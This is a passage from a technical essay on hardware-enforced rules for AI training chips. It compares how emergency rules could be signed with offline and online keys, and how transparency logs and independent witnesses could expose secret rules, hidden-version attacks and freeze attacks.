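The chip maker is subject to its own government too. A law like the Chip Security Act, which Rehman quotes, could change a maker's chips around the world without anyone stealing a key. Secure boot usually requires the maker's signature on firmware, so the maker's government could block a repair for the guarantee processor by forbidding the maker to sign it, even if four approvers had already signed. Rule files would avoid this veto because, in this design, they don't need the maker's signature.

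### Emergencies and offline keys

Fetching offline keys in several capitals might take two days, and an air-gapped cluster might not receive the result for another week. This is far too slow for Dalrymple's aim of allowing a change every ten minutes.

The approvers could give each of their duty officers an online key. If each key had a 20% chance of theft in a year, a thief would have a 5.8% chance of collecting three of five, compared with 0.12% for the offline keys in the earlier calculation.

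Uptane's split between offline and online keys offers a partial solution. Four approvers could use their offline keys to sign a few emergency rules in advance, such as one that blocks all new training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Any three duty officers could then use their online keys to activate one of these rules for 72 hours. A thief who stole three online keys could interrupt training for three days at a time, but could not loosen a limit or write a new rule. The approvers would have to limit how often the emergency rules could be activated, or the thief could keep renewing the interruption.

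An emergency rule should be a temporary layer on top of the ordinary rule. If it were instead issued as a new version, say 14, rollback protection would stop the chips from returning to version 13 afterwards, and four approvers would have to sign a version 15 to restore the old rule.

None of this helps with a cluster that receives one disc a week. A data diode could deliver emergency rules within minutes, but the operator could disconnect it. The chips would detect the disconnection only when a regular file expired, and the emergency might be over by then.

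### Public logs and witnesses

The remaining danger is that enough legitimate signers secretly agree on a special rule for a few chips. Their signatures would be genuine, so the rule would pass all of TUF's checks. A *transparency log*, a public list that people can add to but not delete from, would make such a rule harder to hide, because chips would refuse any rule without proof that it is on the list.

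The log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash, the *tree head*, remains. Altering any entry changes the tree head. A signer can prove that a rule is in a log of a million entries by supplying only about 20 intermediate hashes, or 640 bytes. The chip combines these with the rule's hash and checks that the result matches the tree head.

A dishonest log operator could keep two lists, one for the public and one for the chips it wants to deceive. To guard against this, logs use *witnesses*, independent organisations that sign a tree head only after checking that the new list extends the old one. In Sigsum's design, witnesses check the log at least once a minute and reject tree heads more than five minutes old. The whole process takes five to ten minutes. That is fast enough for ordinary rules but would use up most of Dalrymple's ten minutes.

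Syta and colleagues intend witnesses to ensure that each signed statement becomes public, so an attacker who wants secrecy risks exposure. Witnesses don't have to judge whether a rule is good. Syta and colleagues' prototype collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds and combined them into one short signature. A few dozen witnesses would probably be enough for chip rules. They should include organisations that don't answer to the approvers. Otherwise, the states that approve rules could sign a secret rule and witness it themselves.

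This kind of check suits air-gapped chips because the signers collect the proof and send it with the rule, so the chip does not have to contact the log. The chip needs the public keys of the log and the witnesses, the number of witnesses required, and enough memory to store the last tree head. The approvers could replace these keys through the root file.

Some small devices already keep such proofs. ArmoredWitness' *Device Firmware Verification Tool* reads the three pieces of firmware stored on a device, and a proof for each, and checks that they are authentic and publicly logged. Sigsum also has a library in C, a language common in small devices. Version 1.1.0 of Sigsum's library ignores witness signatures that are in the wrong order, so some valid proofs may now fail if a program assembles them in its own way. Chips that stay in use for years would need a fixed proof format.

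The witnesses' signatures also help a chip establish the time. According to a post on Sigsum's mailing list, a witness signs the tree head together with the time at which it was the latest one the witness had seen. A chip that receives a new proof therefore learns that the current time is no earlier than the signed time. It doesn't learn how much later it is, so the signatures can supplement a clock but not replace one.

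The protection fails if nobody reads the log. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (Hof and Carle, 2017) describes a "hidden version" attack, in which an attacker logs a malicious version, gives it only to the victim, and releases a clean version to everyone else immediately afterwards. With chip rules, the approvers could log a loose version 14 for one favoured data centre and a strict version 15 an hour later. Operators with weekly deliveries would go straight from 13 to 15 and never receive 14. Version 14 would still be in the log, but someone would have to notice it.

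Hof and Carle propose a minimum time between versions so that a hidden version stands out. Their log, which they tested by replaying more than 3,000 Debian updates, also stores the source code of each update. Sigsum stores only hashes and signatures, partly to stop people from filling its logs with unwanted material. A log for chip rules would have only a few authorised signers and short texts, so it could store every rule in full. If it stored only hashes, a reader might find the hash of version 14 but have no way to learn what that version allowed.

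An attacker can also deceive the chip. Glasklar Teknik's *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey* explains that someone who steals the keys of a log and several of its witnesses can create a valid-looking proof that an entry is in the log, while showing everyone else a version without it. An online device might discover this by comparing tree heads with others. An air-gapped chip can't, so its attestations should include the last tree head it accepted, which an inspector could compare with the public log. An operator who benefited from the deception would try to withhold those attestations.

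A log entry also doesn't show that a rule is the latest. Version 12 stays in the log forever, so its proof remains valid after the approvers publish version 13. The chip still needs the timestamp and a trusted clock to detect a freeze attack. If the approvers are willing to issue a rule that openly singles out one company, the log will record it and the chips will enforce it.

Sigsum's signature method would be a problem for chips with long lives. Its 2022 design supports only Ed25519, because fewer options make the software simpler and safer. Ed25519 uses elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer could forge the signatures of the log and all its witnesses. A chip meant to check proofs for ten years would need a log with quantum-resistant signatures, or a way to change the method later.
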